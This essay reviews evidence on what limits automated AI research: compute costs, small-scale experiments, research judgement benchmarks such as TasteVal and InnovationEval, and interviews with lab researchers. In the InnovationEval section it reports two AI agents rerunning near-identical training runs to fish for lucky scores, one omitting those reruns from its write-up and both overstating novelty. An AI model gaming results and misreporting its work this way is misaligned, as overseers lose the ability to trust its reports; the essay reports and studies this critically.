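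The 20,000-fold figure needs caution, though, because the largest run in the study would take one H100 about an hour, and the extrapolation goes 100,000 times further. Epoch AI attributes the small scale to a shortage of compute, which itself illustrates the problem. The study also relied on earlier papers for its estimate of the gains from better data, and it left out the later stages of training. Epoch AI thinks better data explains the past year's progress more easily than designs that improve with scale do, because capabilities rose without much growth in training compute. It is much less clear whether gains from data carry over from small models to large ones.

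A lab can track a change's efficiency gain over several model sizes, as Microsoft AI does with its ladder. For example, a change might have a gain of 1.30 in a small test, 1.20 in one ten times larger and 1.11 in one ten times larger again. If the decline continues, the gain will be about 1.02 after another tenfold increase and 0.94 after one more, so the change would harm a big model even though it helped in every test. But if noise throws each measurement off by about 2.5%, the forecast for the largest size will be off by about 5.5%, nearly enough to hide whether the change helps or hurts.

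A lab that doubts a forecast based on small experiments can run a larger one, but if each experiment is ten times larger than the one before, the new one takes nine times as much compute as all the earlier ones combined. Small experiments are therefore better at ruling out bad ideas than at confirming good ones. This makes large tests hard to replace and makes researchers who can recognize a trend one step earlier very valuable.

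### What AI engineers cost in chips

Greenblatt answered Ruthenis's objection about chips with his estimate that fifty AI engineers would cost $400,000 a year. He assumed that each copy writes 70 tokens a second when active, so that together they write about 28 billion tokens a year, at $15 per million. He compared this with the cost of running experiments on 2,000 chips, which at $2 an hour each comes to $35 million a year, about 85 times as much.

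Another participant calculated that if a lab spent as much on experiments as on running the agents, each agent would have $8,000 a year for experiments, enough to rent about one chip for the hours it spent waiting. The participant argued that many unreliable researchers with one chip each might well achieve less than a few excellent ones with tens of thousands of chips. Greenblatt replied that labs would probably spend at least five times as much on experiments as on the agents.

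Chips seem to have become more expensive since then. Clawdbytes (2026), a news digest, reports that Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for a data centre equivalent to about 300,000 H100s, plus part of another. That is at most $50,000 a year for each H100, or $5.70 an hour. The true figure must be lower because the price includes the second site. At that upper limit, Greenblatt's 2,000 chips would cost $100 million a year.

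Higher rent also makes the agents more expensive, since they run on the same kind of chip. The table is based on the assumption that token prices have risen at the same rate as the rent, from $15 to $43 per million. The last column is for agents that work without a break, think at length and call on helpers, and so use twenty times as many tokens.

| | Greenblatt's sum | Late 2026, same workload | Late 2026, twenty times the tokens |
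|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens a year, 50 agents | 28 billion | 28 billion | 550 billion |
| Cost of the agents | $0.4 million | $1.2 million | $24 million |
| Cost of 2,000 chips | $35 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| Break-even gain | 1.2% | 1.2% | 31% |

The break-even gain is how much more the lab must learn from each remaining chip-hour if it pays for the agents out of its experiment budget. With the original workload, this gain is very small and does not depend on the price of chips. An agent that fixed one wasteful piece of code could save many times its own cost.

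With twenty times the tokens, Ruthenis's objection is a serious one. The agents then take almost a quarter of the budget, and each costs about $470,000 a year, as much as a well-paid engineer, whose thinking uses no compute. A 31% gain is still quite possible, but a lab couldn't count on it. The lab could switch off any agents that weren't worth their cost.

The assumed $43 may be too high. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to late 2026, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing power can therefore do nearly 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. The best models may cost more than this average suggests, and the number of tokens an agent uses matters more than either price.

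### Saving compute, and where the savings run out

Engineers can make up for a shortage of chips most directly by writing faster code. A team that raises its useful arithmetic from 20% to 30% of a chip's peak can run 50% more experiments on the same chips. Better tools also catch bugs before a job starts, so fewer runs crash or produce unusable results.

Stopping weak runs early can save more. Suppose a lab has 16 ideas that each need 100 chip-hours for a full test, or 1,600 in all. It could run all of them for 10 hours, continue the best four to 30 hours and take only the best two to the end. This uses 380 chip-hours, less than a quarter as much. But half-finished runs can be misleading, because some methods start slowly and win later. Labs also usually make smaller adjustments to the model towards the end of a run, and models improve a good deal at that point.

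Making tests smaller saves the most compute, as long as their results still predict what happens at larger scale. Engineers can do much less to reduce the compute needed for tests that have to be large. Suppose a lab uses 70% of its experiment compute to screen ideas and 30% for tests near full size. Faster code cuts the compute needed for both by a third, and early stopping then cuts the remaining screening compute by more than three quarters. The lab can now do the same work with 31% of its original compute, or 3.2 times as much work with all of it. But the large tests account for nearly two thirds of that 31%, so even if screening needed no compute, the lab could do at most five times as much work as before.

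Forethought is more hopeful, because algorithmic progress reduces the compute each experiment needs. Between 2012 and 2019, the compute needed to train an image-recognition system to a fixed standard fell 44-fold. If such improvement continues, a lab with a fixed stock of chips could run more experiments each year and finish each one sooner. This helps with questions that researchers can answer using a model of fixed ability. But labs also use better methods to train more capable models, and they then want to test ideas on those models, so a full-size test takes as much compute as before.

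Labs need time to get more chips. In a 2025 essay, Epoch AI estimated that buying tens of thousands takes about half a year, building a data centre for more takes one to two years, and building a new chip factory takes four to five years. It predicted that growth in compute would slow as projects became larger, since each tenfold increase adds about a year of delay.

Spending on compute has not slowed yet. Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (2026) puts growth in OpenAI's spending at threefold a year. Some of this money pays for higher prices rather than more chips. Sacra reports that Anthropic blamed a fall in its profit margin mainly on $5 billion of expensive short-term compute. Labs also need the same chips to serve users, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) puts growth in demand for tokens at about tenfold a year and growth in supply at three- to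 fourfold. A lab that wants to run many more experiments this quarter has to outbid other buyers for chips or take them from its own customers.

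## Senior research judgement

*Research judgement*, also called "taste", is skill in four kinds of decision: choosing directions, choosing experiments, interpreting results and deciding what to commit to. A person or an AI system can be good at one and poor at another. With better judgement, a lab that can't get more chips this quarter can still run better experiments on the ones it has.

Choosing a direction means deciding which problem deserves months of work, and a wrong choice may take a year to show. Choosing an experiment means finding the smallest test that would change what the lab does next. Reading a result often means judging whether a disappointing number reflects a bad idea or a bug, and a researcher who misjudges this can abandon a good idea or waste compute on a bad one. The last decision is whether to include a change in a large training run.

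Gains in choosing ideas and in reading results multiply. Suppose a lab tests 200 ideas a month, one in 20 is good, and researchers wrongly discard 30% of the good ones because of bugs. The lab gets 7 useful changes. If better choices make one idea in 10 good, and more careful reading of results cuts the wrongly discarded share to 10%, it gets 18. With its old judgement, the lab would have to test about 510 ideas a month to match that.

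### Why a few people's attention might set the pace

A lab can hire more engineers and rent more chips, but doubling the number of people who plan a final training run doesn't halve the time planning takes. A lab plans only one or two of these runs at a time, and the changes that go into a run have to work together. A small group therefore chooses them jointly, and its members all have to read the same results and discuss them.

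Ruthenis built his side of the January 2025 exchange on this point. He divided research labour into four layers:

1. Routine software engineering.
2. Moderately difficult systems design and optimisation.
3. New ideas for making models more capable.
4. High-level decisions about architectures and strategy, including the decision to commit heavily to one idea out of many.

In his account, the inputs to the fourth layer are the senior researchers' thinking and conversations with each other, the results of the major experiments they have ordered, and the pool of ideas that nobody has yet tried at large scale. AI that speeds up the lower layers can deliver experimental results sooner but does not change the researchers' thinking and conversations, so he estimates a doubling at most.

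The estimate depends on how much of the work is senior thinking. In the imaginary lab where an idea takes 100 days, people spend 50 of them on engineering and 20 on senior decisions. If engineering took no time, those 70 days of labour would fall to 20, making the labour 3.5 times as fast. The ceiling would be two only if senior decisions took up half the working time, and Ruthenis had no measurements to show that they do. Senior researchers can also think about one project while another is running, so they delay the lab only when decisions pile up.

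There are signs that this has started. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that staff using strong models produce far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue, and that human review of code has become a bottleneck. It also argues that ideas as important as the Transformer arrive years apart, and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, labs rarely have to make the hardest decisions in the fourth layer, though they could still lose a lot by getting one wrong.

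Ruthenis also assumed that AI short of human-level generality wouldn't improve the pool of ideas. But small pilot runs can improve the pool even if nobody has better ideas, so his assumption depends on his doubts about small experiments.

His remaining premise was that AI couldn't do the senior researchers' thinking for them. He wrote that models had made roughly no progress at this from GPT-3 to OpenAI's o1. Greenblatt disagreed fairly strongly and thought an experiment might settle the question, but neither of them had an experiment to cite.

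Greenblatt also questioned whether judgement was scarce. Most people with relevant experience he had spoken to thought that it mattered somewhat, that plenty of people had it, and that fast execution mattered about as much or more. He noted that labs seem to want good engineers about as much as research scientists. He added that AI with passable judgement would save senior researchers a lot of attention, since it wouldn't have to stop for guidance at every step.

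The views of unnamed colleagues are weak evidence, and hiring indicates what limits progress at the margin, not what sets its maximum pace. Even if good judgement were common, decisions could be slow if only a few people had the authority to make them. That would be partly an organisational problem, since a lab could give more researchers their own chip budgets and leave the senior group only the decisions that can't be split.

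### Judgement as a multiplier on experiments

Arguments like this are hard to settle while judgement has no unit of measurement. Oliver Sourbut, who has written several pieces on automating research, treats judgement as close to a direct multiplier on the rate of discovery. In his account, doubling a lab's compute doubles that rate because the lab can run twice as many experiments, and doubling its judgement has the same effect because it proposes useful experiments twice as often.

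In Sourbut's account, researchers build up judgement by observing experiments, at first hand or through other people's reports. It also fades, because people forget and because experience with last year's models applies less and less to this year's. He gives no formula, but the simplest one that fits his description is

J = e · X / δ

Judgement settles at the level J = eX/δ, where X is the number of experiments observed each month, e is how much a researcher learns from each, and δ is the fraction of judgement that goes out of date each month. Progress is proportional to X times J, so doubling the experiments would double progress at first and eventually quadruple it, once J had doubled as well. But faster progress also makes old experience obsolete sooner. If δ doubles too, J stays the same and progress only doubles.

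On this view, a lab short of compute also develops judgement slowly. Hiring more people doesn't help much unless they learn more from each experiment. AI systems might learn more from each one, since every copy of a model could learn from every log in the company. Sourbut allows for a one-off gain from absorbing textbooks and interviews with experts, but expects the judgement gained this way to fade like any other.

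Sourbut is also sceptical that thinking longer can replace experience. Suppose the quality of ideas follows a bell curve and a researcher can always recognise the best of a batch. The best of 10 ideas is on average 1.5 standard deviations better than a typical one, the best of 100 is 2.5 better and the best of 1,000 only 3.2. Real researchers also build on their earlier ideas, as he acknowledges, so this calculation probably underestimates the returns to thinking longer.

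The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* represents judgement as a number that multiplies the rate at which a lab gets through experiments. Its values follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with the median researcher at a lab at 1 and one at the 99.9th percentile at 3.7. The model also assumes that experiment compute has diminishing returns, so throughput grows at most as compute to the power 0.65. The table shows how much compute a median researcher would need to match a better one.

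| Researcher's percentile | Judgement | Compute needed, if returns don't diminish | Compute needed, with the 0.65 exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50th | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 90th | 1.7 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| 99th | 2.7 | 2.7 | 4.6 |
| 99.9th | 3.7 | 3.7 | 7.5 |

The values in the last column would be even higher if the lab were also short of engineers. By this estimate, replacing a median researcher with one of the very best is worth more than two years of growth in computing capacity at the recent rate of 2.6-fold a year.

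The figure of 3.7 is itself a judgement call. The forecasters checked the shape of the curve against a survey with only twelve responses. The model also averages judgement across the whole staff, although the best researchers probably matter more than the average implies because they set directions for everyone else. When a reader raised this, one of the forecasters agreed and said they had meant to change it but had run out of time. If the best researchers do matter more, AI has to match them, not typical researchers, before it helps much with decisions.

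### Tests of choosing experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) turned the idea of a multiplier into a test. Each of its eight tasks sets a fixed research problem, in areas such as selecting training data or fine-tuning a model, and allows 40 hours on one H100. The person or model under test only describes experiments and interprets the reports. The same separate AI agent always writes and runs the code, so differences in coding skill don't affect the scores. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and used the best expert attempt at each task as the standard.

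compute multiplier = (GPU-hours the expert needs to reach a score) / (GPU-hours the model needs to reach it)

A model that takes 20 hours to get a result that took the expert 40 hours on the same chip has a multiplier of 2. Halving the time is more useful than halving the number of chips, because the time saved can go into further rounds of learning from results.

The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37, and its runs cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's. GPT-4, from 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03 and o1 had 0.07. The multiplier had more than doubled, but both models were so far below the experts that a user might well have noticed no difference, which helps to explain Ruthenis's impression in early 2025. Since December 2025 the multiplier has doubled about every three months. Ruthenis's premise no longer holds for choosing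 experiments on a problem that someone else has set.

Ruthenis also expected that any AI able to pick out the best ideas reliably would make human thinking unnecessary. Opus 5.5 has not made it unnecessary, which suggests that an AI can have some components of judgement without the others more easily than he assumed.

The result is narrower than "better than experts" implies, because TasteVal tasks supply a clean score after every experiment and frontier research often doesn't. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method from a slightly older model, Opus 5.0, on four tasks, its multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The experts still had the score, so 0.54 understates the model's relative performance, and four tasks are too few to measure the drop precisely. Ignoring speed, the quality of the models' final results has also improved much more steadily, doubling about every 15 months with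 no sign of acceleration.

None of the 540 final model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the literature, and most of the successful ones combined known methods. The experts' submissions were similar: 20% tuned an existing recipe, 72% combined published components and 8% modified a published component. A problem that fits on one chip for 40 hours may not require invention, so the test can't show whether models are worse than people at inventing methods.

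Anthropic has tested its models on decisions from its own research. It found 129 moments in early 2026 when a researcher working with Claude took a wrong turn, showed models the session up to that point and asked each for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared each answer with what the researcher did. Opus 4.5, from November 2025, gave the better answer 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview, from April 2026, did so 64% of the time.

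Anthropic acknowledges that these moments favour the models, because the researcher had chosen badly in all of them. In a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. Taking both rates at face value, a model would beat the researcher overall only if more than two thirds of the researcher's decisions were wrong. The judge also had the actual outcome of the researcher's choice but could only predict the outcome of the model's. A model is useful as a second opinion long before its suggestions are better on average, provided the researcher can recognise the better ones.

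Claude-based agents did much better on a longer project with a fixed goal, which was to find ways for a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. Progress was measured by how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents designed their own experiments and closed 97%, using a total of 800 hours of work and about $18,000 of compute. However, people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

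Good judgement can also make an experiment unnecessary, if the researcher can predict how it will turn out. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) describes a system that guesses which of two ideas will work better, and reports 63.6% accuracy on unpublished ideas that researchers had then carried out. A lab that could test only one idea from each pair would pick the better one 27% more often with this system than by tossing a coin. That is accurate enough to save some work on small experiments, but it is a weak basis for skipping a large one.

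### InnovationEval and the reading of results

Epoch AI's InnovationEval removes most of the help that TasteVal gives. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes its first results. The test measures whether a model can discover a method as good as one that human researchers recently published, without having seen the paper. The method to match was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

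Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each got 3,000 GPU-hours, 75 times the TasteVal budget, and no internet access. They had to invent a training technique that beat SDPO, a strong existing one, which meant proposing ideas, writing the code, interpreting the results and deciding when to stop. On a generous reading, Sol's technique achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. At similar training times, the part of the technique that counted under the rules achieved only 15%, and even that gain seems to have come from methods Sol already knew. Fable 5's technique gave no improvement.

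Both agents, Fable 5 and Sol, repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", while Sol left its reruns out of its write-up. Both also overstated how novel their methods were. Owen and Bye conclude that a person would have to check all of the work carefully.

Checking agents' results uses up the attention that AI is supposed to save. If agents send 20 promising results a week and each takes half a day to check, the lab needs two people who do nothing else, even if only four of the results are real. Jaffe and Sherburn saw a milder form of the same weakness in Fable 5.1, a successor to Fable 5, which rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. The strongest experts began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller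 than that.

Two newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, but this helped them less than one might expect. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the method, but still fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 began to implement SDPO and gave up after several negative experiments. Owen and Bye reasonably take these failures as evidence that execution is still a bottleneck, but Fable 5.1's decision to stop was also a failure of judgement. The method was already known to work, so the poor results probably came from the code or the settings, but the model seems to have treated them as evidence against the method.

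InnovationEval has so far covered a single innovation, and labs have since released stronger models than the two used in the main test. The human standard is also very demanding, because SDPO worked well enough to publish. Most human researchers given the same 3,000 GPU-hours probably wouldn't find something as good, though nobody ran that comparison. The 15% therefore measures the models against a successful paper, while TasteVal's 2.3 measures the model against experts who worked under the same conditions. The two results are compatible. Current models can search efficiently for improvements when the score is clear, but they are unreliable when they also have to find the idea and check their own evidence.

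### Choosing directions and committing to them

According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), people at the company still set priorities, judge results and decide whether to scale a system up. AISI found more generally that people still do the first two. High-level planning made up a tiny share of what OpenAI's coding agents wrote in the first eight months of 2026. That fits the company's description but is weak evidence on its own, since one sentence of planning can redirect a month of work.

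Skill at choosing research directions is hard to test because the outcome may take years to arrive. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) uses expert opinion as a substitute, testing whether models can predict which of two research proposals experienced AI safety researchers prefer. On 92 pairs, another researcher would agree with the preferred answer an estimated 77% of the time. Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, and most other models were close to the 50% expected from guessing.

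The 77% applies only to cases that the team had selected for agreement. Before discussing the proposals, the researchers agreed 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Some of the disagreement came from misreading, and discussion reduced it. Still, if experienced people often can't agree which of two proposals is better, either good judgement about research directions is rare or the proposals contain too little information for anyone to tell. A lab would benefit from better judges in the first case but would have to run the experiments to find out which is better in the second.

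Another proxy for research judgement is how well proposals match what researchers did next. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 AI-written proposals with the papers that human researchers went on to publish in four areas of computer science. The models did far worse than the human communities, mainly because they could find the general direction but not the concrete approach. However, because proposals are scored on agreement with the research community, an unusual one counts as a miss even if it would have worked.

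Studies in other fields disagree about where AI's research judgement is weak. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better political economy studies than those a leading scholar had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions. In biology, *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) found that agents interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. The best agents met about 41% of the criteria, which were based on a real laboratory's decisions. One-sentence hints showed that the agents often had the necessary knowledge.

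Forecasts depend on whether these skills improve together. Jaffe and Sherburn replaced one forecaster's estimate in the AI Futures Project's model with the trend they measured. This raised the probability, from 51% to 88%, that better judgement alone would make each doubling of AI capability arrive faster than the last. But the calculation assumes that AI gets better at choosing problems, which TasteVal doesn't test, as fast as it gets better at choosing experiments. The results on research proposals give some reason to doubt that, so 88% is probably too high.

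No public test covers the decision to commit to a large run. Microsoft AI's final run used as much compute as 800 to 1,500 of its larger architecture tests, so cutting the risk of wasting such a run from 10% to 5% would save, on average, the compute of 40 to 75 tests. The real saving is smaller because a lab can usually stop a failing run early. The decision is also the hardest to learn. A researcher may see the results of hundreds of small experiments in a year but only a few final runs, and the models and methods will have changed by the next one.

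## What researchers at frontier labs say limits them

In 2024, before AI agents did much of the coding, interviewers were already asking researchers what slowed their work. Comparing their answers with later ones gives some idea of how the limits have changed.

### Eight interviews about the working day

*Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) gives a full account of Epoch AI's interviews with eight AI researchers. Owen spent an hour with each, asking about their daily work, what they expected AI to automate within five years and how to test for it. Only three worked, or had recently worked, at large industry labs. Two worked on open-source projects, two were graduate students and one was at a start-up.

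All eight researchers said that engineering and debugging took a great deal of time. Six stressed that planning and forming hypotheses were vital, though their descriptions suggest these took much less time. One said that an uninteresting topic spoils all the work that follows.

Owen also showed them a sample task in which an AI agent replaces one component of a language model with a more efficient variant, then trains and tests the result. One researcher, who had once spent at least a month on variants of that component, said that a model able to do such work would automate 60% of their time. Another said it would save "hours or days in a multi-month project". By Amdahl's law, the first researcher could work at most 2.5 times as fast. If the second saved three days out of sixty, the gain would be about 5%. Both may well have been right about their own jobs, so it is hard to estimate the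 effect on a whole lab from eight such answers.

The second researcher also doubted that time spent coding only slows research. Someone who writes a new method by hand sees every choice that went into it, and needs to remember those choices when the results look wrong. If so, automating the coding could save hours but make the results harder to interpret.

Three of the eight researchers mentioned compute, but mainly as an obstacle to automation. They thought a lab might rather use spare chips for experiments than for running AI agents. The interviews are decent evidence of how researchers spent their time in 2024. They don't show whether more engineers or more chips would have sped up research more, because Owen didn't ask about that.

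### Five interviews about a fully automated lab

Compute is far more prominent in Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), largely because the interviewers asked a different question. In March 2024 they asked five current or former researchers at leading AI companies to imagine that 30 AI copies replaced each employee, each thinking 30 times as fast. The company would have 900 times as much labour and enough extra chips to run the copies, but its compute for experiments and training would keep growing at the usual rate.

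With that much labour, the answers come close to an upper limit on what research labour can achieve. This limit includes senior judgement, because the copies also choose experiments and set priorities. Engineering alone would presumably achieve less.

Most of the five researchers said the main constraint was how long experiments take to run, but they distinguished between small and large experiments. Most of the time spent on a small experiment goes into coding it, so faster coding would let a lab try many more ideas at small scale. Faster coding would help less with large experiments, because researchers usually find most of the bugs at small scale first, and the chips would still take just as long to do the calculations.

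The interviewers also collected numbers. The last column of the table applies only to the experimental part of a project.

| Researcher | Speed-up of one past project | Speed-up of AI progress overall | Gain from using smaller experiments where possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 for three years' worth of progress, 3 for thirty | 5% |
| 2 | 2 to 10 | 3.3 for five years' worth | More than from removing all bugs (1.5 to 2 times) |
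| 3 | 8 to 11, possibly far more | 20 for sixty years' worth | 10 times |
| 4 | 10 | 10 for three years' worth, about 3 for ten | "Massively speeds things up" |
| 5 | No estimate | 3 for three years' worth, 5 to 10 for ten | 15% to 20% |

None of the researchers expected 900 times the labour to make progress more than about 20 times as fast. Their estimates varied widely, and much of the disagreement seems to be about whether small experiments can replace large ones. Researcher 1 expected almost no gain from smaller experiments and gave the lowest estimates, while researcher 3 expected a tenfold gain and gave the highest.

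Researcher 5 doesn't fit this pattern. The gains they expected from fewer bugs, better design, smaller experiments and better priorities multiply to a speed-up of only about 1.5 times, yet the overall estimates run from 3 to 10. Time saved outside experiments could make up the difference, but a tenfold speed-up would only be possible if experiments take no more than about 15% of the time today. More likely, these were quick guesses that nobody checked against each other. The researchers emphasised how uncertain they were.

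Two of the comments concern the marginal limit. One researcher said a backlog of jobs was already waiting for chips. Another said fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further for a particular purpose, was "more talent-limited than compute-limited". Forethought found all five people through its authors' professional contacts and thinks they best represent researchers who expect fairly fast progress.

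### Where the 95% comes from

In January 2025, Ruthenis cited a remark by Ilya Sutskever on the value of big experiments. Sutskever had made it seven and a half years earlier, on 12 June 2017, in an email updating his OpenAI co-founders Greg Brockman and Elon Musk. OpenAI (2024) published the email during a legal dispute with Musk.

Sutskever wrote that "95% of progress comes from the ability to run big experiments quickly" and that running many experiments in parallel was much less useful. He was comparing two uses of a cluster, not chips with engineers. In the past, he explained, a large cluster let a company run more experiments but didn't let it run a single large one quickly, so a university lab could still compete with Google. Several groups had recently found ways to make hundreds of chips work on one experiment. That was largely an engineering achievement, so engineers deserve some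 of the credit for the 95%.

In the email, Sutskever also asked for ten times as many GPUs within one to two months. OpenAI was training a system to play the video game Dota 2, and he expected the full five-a-side version to need fewer experiments, each at least ten times larger. Musk replied the next morning that they should find the cheapest way to stop compute from being a constraint. Sutskever gave no data for the 95%, and the figure seems to be emphasis rather than a measurement.

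In his other emails from the period, he named different limits. In February 2016 he wrote that the field couldn't build AI because it lacked key ideas, that top people produce such ideas, and that massive clusters "play a less important role". In July 2017, a month after the remark about big experiments, he wrote that OpenAI was "now bottlenecked by number of smart people trying out ideas". In the same email he proposed going from 600 GPUs to 5,000 as soon as possible, and from 55 staff to 200 by January 2020.

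These statements don't necessarily conflict, because they address different questions. The 2016 statement is about what stood between the whole field and human-level AI. The June 2017 statement is about how to use a cluster, and the July one is about the marginal limit at a small company that had just worked out how to organise its team. People on either side of the argument over whether compute limits AI research can therefore find one to quote.

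In the July email, he also explained why speed mattered so much to him. He thought breakthroughs had consistently come from models that took seven to ten days to train, because people lose track of the details when an experiment takes longer. He called this a fact about human psychology. It may apply much less to AI systems that do research and can reread a complete log in seconds, although a slow experiment would still delay their next one.

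By late 2025 Sutskever was stressing ideas again. In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (2025), he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that models generalise "dramatically worse than people" and called this a fundamental problem. If he is right, more chips for the current methods may not be enough, though testing a new method would still require chips.

### Two camps in 2025

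In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy institute at Georgetown University, held a day-and-a-half closed-door meeting of people from frontier labs, government, universities and civil society. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants with strong views mostly fell into two camps. One expected rapid progress towards very high degrees of automation, and the other expected slower progress that would level off much earlier.

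The participants often talked past each other because they had different pictures of how automation proceeds. The workshop report, whose authors include Greenblatt, sets out four:

- *Explosion.* AI does a growing share of the research, and the faster pace soon overcomes whatever was hard to automate at first. No bottleneck lasts long enough to set a ceiling.
- *Fizzle.* AI does a growing share here too, but the research yields too little for the compute and other inputs it uses, so capabilities level off.
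- *Amdahl's law.* Some activities, such as devising whole research programmes, resist automation and set a ceiling on the speed of everything else.
- *Expanding pie.* Progress keeps requiring new kinds of work that only people can do, so they remain central even if research goes very fast.

Sceptics and optimists can both explain away evidence against their views. In mid-2025, for example, AI models were poor at operating a mouse and keyboard. To a sceptic this suggested limited general intelligence, while an optimist could blame poor software tools and expect rapid improvement once somebody fixed them. When AI takes over another set of tasks, the optimist sees a trend, but the sceptic can answer that those tasks were unusually easy to specify and check. Toner and colleagues concluded that new data might not settle the dispute in advance, but they still wanted more, including a record of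 whether human researchers keep having to take on new kinds of work.

A larger set of interviews from the following two months shows a similar range of views. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 people, including seven who worked at frontier labs and four who had left one. The participants, all anonymous, included people from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Compute came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews and data in 5. Fifteen people distinguished between having ideas and carrying them out, and often expected AI to have more trouble with the ideas.

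Field and colleagues asked what might stand in the way of automated AI research, so these counts don't show directly what was slowing researchers down at the time. Some of those who raised compute regarded it as an engineering problem that more scaling would solve. Only 25 of the 182 people invited agreed to talk.

One scientist at a frontier lab called human time a "massive binding constraint" that would disappear once models could judge their own answers well enough. Two participants thought it was easy to come up with ideas but hard to tell good ones from bad ones. On both views, research lacks reliable judgement of results, which an AI that only writes code faster would not supply.

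### What the labs reported in 2026

By 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were both saying that ordinary engineering limited their research less than it had before. Several teams at OpenAI used to hold office hours to help researchers fix experiments that wouldn't run. Attendance fell during the year, and one team stopped holding them, apparently because coding agents now do much of the troubleshooting. This is better evidence than opinion, because researchers had been waiting for that help and many no longer needed it.

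OpenAI expects the least automatable tasks to take up more of its researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks. It calls compute "another gating factor" that may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink. On this account, human attention is still a major limit, and compute may overtake it later. OpenAI reports that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its agents completed successfully between February and July needed at least one human intervention.

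Anthropic gives more weight to compute. In its June 2026 report, the company says that doing the work now takes almost no human time, although it still uses compute. It says people keep an advantage in choosing problems, deciding which results to trust and recognising dead ends. But it argues that large-scale progress is "mostly a function of tools and resources", because these determine how many experiments a lab can run and how quickly. Both claims can be true, since people can be better than AI at something that doesn't limit the lab's pace. The Decoder notes that compute alone limits the pace in the most extreme of Anthropic's three scenarios for the future.

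According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic calls its code-review bottleneck a textbook example of Amdahl's law. The bottleneck also fits the expanding-pie picture, at least for now, because agents created much of the reviewing that people have to do. AI can take over some of this reviewing. When Anthropic ran its automated reviewer on old code, it estimated that the tool would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website.

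Senior people at both companies, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, co-authored a more cautious paper in September. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) lists four things that could hold back automated research: diminishing returns, shortages of compute or data, tasks that resist automation, and slow processes such as long training runs. The paper calls the evidence on compute mixed and says nobody has good data on which tasks will remain hard to automate.

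It is slightly odd that Pachocki and Clark signed this, because their employers hold much of the missing information. Chan and colleagues want to know, for instance, how companies divide research spending between people, experiments and AI agents, and they urge governments to consider making companies report such figures. They also quote Google's statement that its staff use AI in almost all coding, technical design and research ideation, "to different degrees depending on the task", but this doesn't tell us what its researchers are short of.

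### Why such testimony can mislead

Researchers' complaints may not reflect where most of their time goes. Someone who waits two days for chips and then spends eight days debugging may well complain about the chips, because waiting, unlike debugging, doesn't feel like part of the job. A long queue is also weak evidence of a serious shortage if teams don't pay for the compute they use.

The length of the backlog that Forethought's interviewee described doesn't by itself show how valuable the waiting experiments are. Suppose a lab has 1,000 chips and enough jobs to fill 1,500. If it runs the best jobs first and the rest are worth a tenth as much per chip, buying 500 more chips would clear the queue but raise the value of the research by only 5%. The interviewee's backlog could be like this, or it could be full of excellent experiments.

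The limits also depend on the kind of work people do. In Owen's interviews, people who worked on small experiments barely mentioned the work of running them, while two who dealt with large jobs described it as a significant challenge. One of the two tracked training jobs in a painstakingly maintained spreadsheet. There is a similar difference between pretraining, in which a model learns from an enormous body of text, and the later stages, known as post-training. Pretraining staff need very large runs, so they naturally complain about chips. The researcher who thought fine-tuning was short of talent was talking about post-training, in March 2024. Reinforcement learning has since come to use far more chips, so the same person might answer differently today.

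Hours spent also don't measure value added, as one of Owen's participants stressed. Suppose a researcher spends 10 hours choosing a project and 290 hours carrying it out. Choosing twice as fast would save 5 hours, less than 2% of the total, whereas choosing well enough that twice as many projects succeed would double the useful output. A time diary is therefore a fairly good guide to how much time faster engineering could save, but it gives almost no information about the value of better judgement. Companies also rely on staff estimates of how much AI speeds them up, which raise further problems. According to the *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, Anthropic based one judgement about a model's ability to automate research mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

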